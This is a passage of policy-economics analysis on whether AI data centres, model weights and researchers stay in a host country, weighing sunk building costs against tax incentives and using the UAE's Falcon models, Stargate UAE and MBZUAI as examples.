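Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, do the least to tie a company to a place. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about 27 minutes. A company could train a model in Patagonia, then copy it abroad and delete it from the computers there the same afternoon. The UAE's Technology Innovation Institute, a government laboratory, released the weights of its Falcon models in 2023 for anyone to download. This spread the institute's reputation but did not require users to come to Abu Dhabi.

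Buildings and grid links give a company a much stronger reason to stay than chips do. Suppose a $30bn data centre consists of $20bn of chips and $10bn of buildings and electrical equipment. After about five years, the owner has to buy new chips wherever it operates, but if it leaves, it also has to pay for a second set of buildings and electrical equipment. At a discount rate of 8%, that $10bn comes to $800m a year, which is dM in the staying condition. A ten-point tax advantage on a profit of $1.5bn is worth only $150m a year, so the owner would probably stay even if the advantage disappeared.

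The calculation is less favourable if the building ages as well. Racks of new AI chips use several times as much power as older ones and often need liquid cooling, so a refit can be expensive. A building is also worth little without new chips, and the US government can block their export to the UAE. A 30-year tax guarantee like Argentina's would cover about six generations of chips, and the company could choose each time whether to install the next one in Patagonia or Texas.

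A data centre that stays does not necessarily attract others. Neighbouring data centres can share a power line or a maintenance firm, but they also compete for electricity. Data centres have few employees who could start companies or take their knowledge to a new employer. The benefit of locating near other data centres, A(n), is therefore small, and a country could keep every data centre it attracts without developing an AI cluster.

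Researchers could form a cluster, but they can also leave. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index ranked the UAE among the countries with the highest net arrivals of AI specialists relative to their number of LinkedIn users. A small country can rank highly on this measure with few arrivals, and the measure relies on skills that users list themselves. The same index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones.

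The index also put private investment in British AI companies in 2024 at $4.5bn, less than a sixth of what Stargate UAE alone will cost. But the index counts money that AI companies raise from private investors, and most of the spending on Stargate UAE will go on chips and buildings. The campus is therefore weak evidence that the UAE has companies or researchers on the same scale.

The UAE is also trying to attract AI researchers. In 2019 Abu Dhabi founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which offers scholarships and recruits professors from around the world. The university has trained several large models. In 2025 it opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley, where it could hire people who did not want to move to Abu Dhabi.
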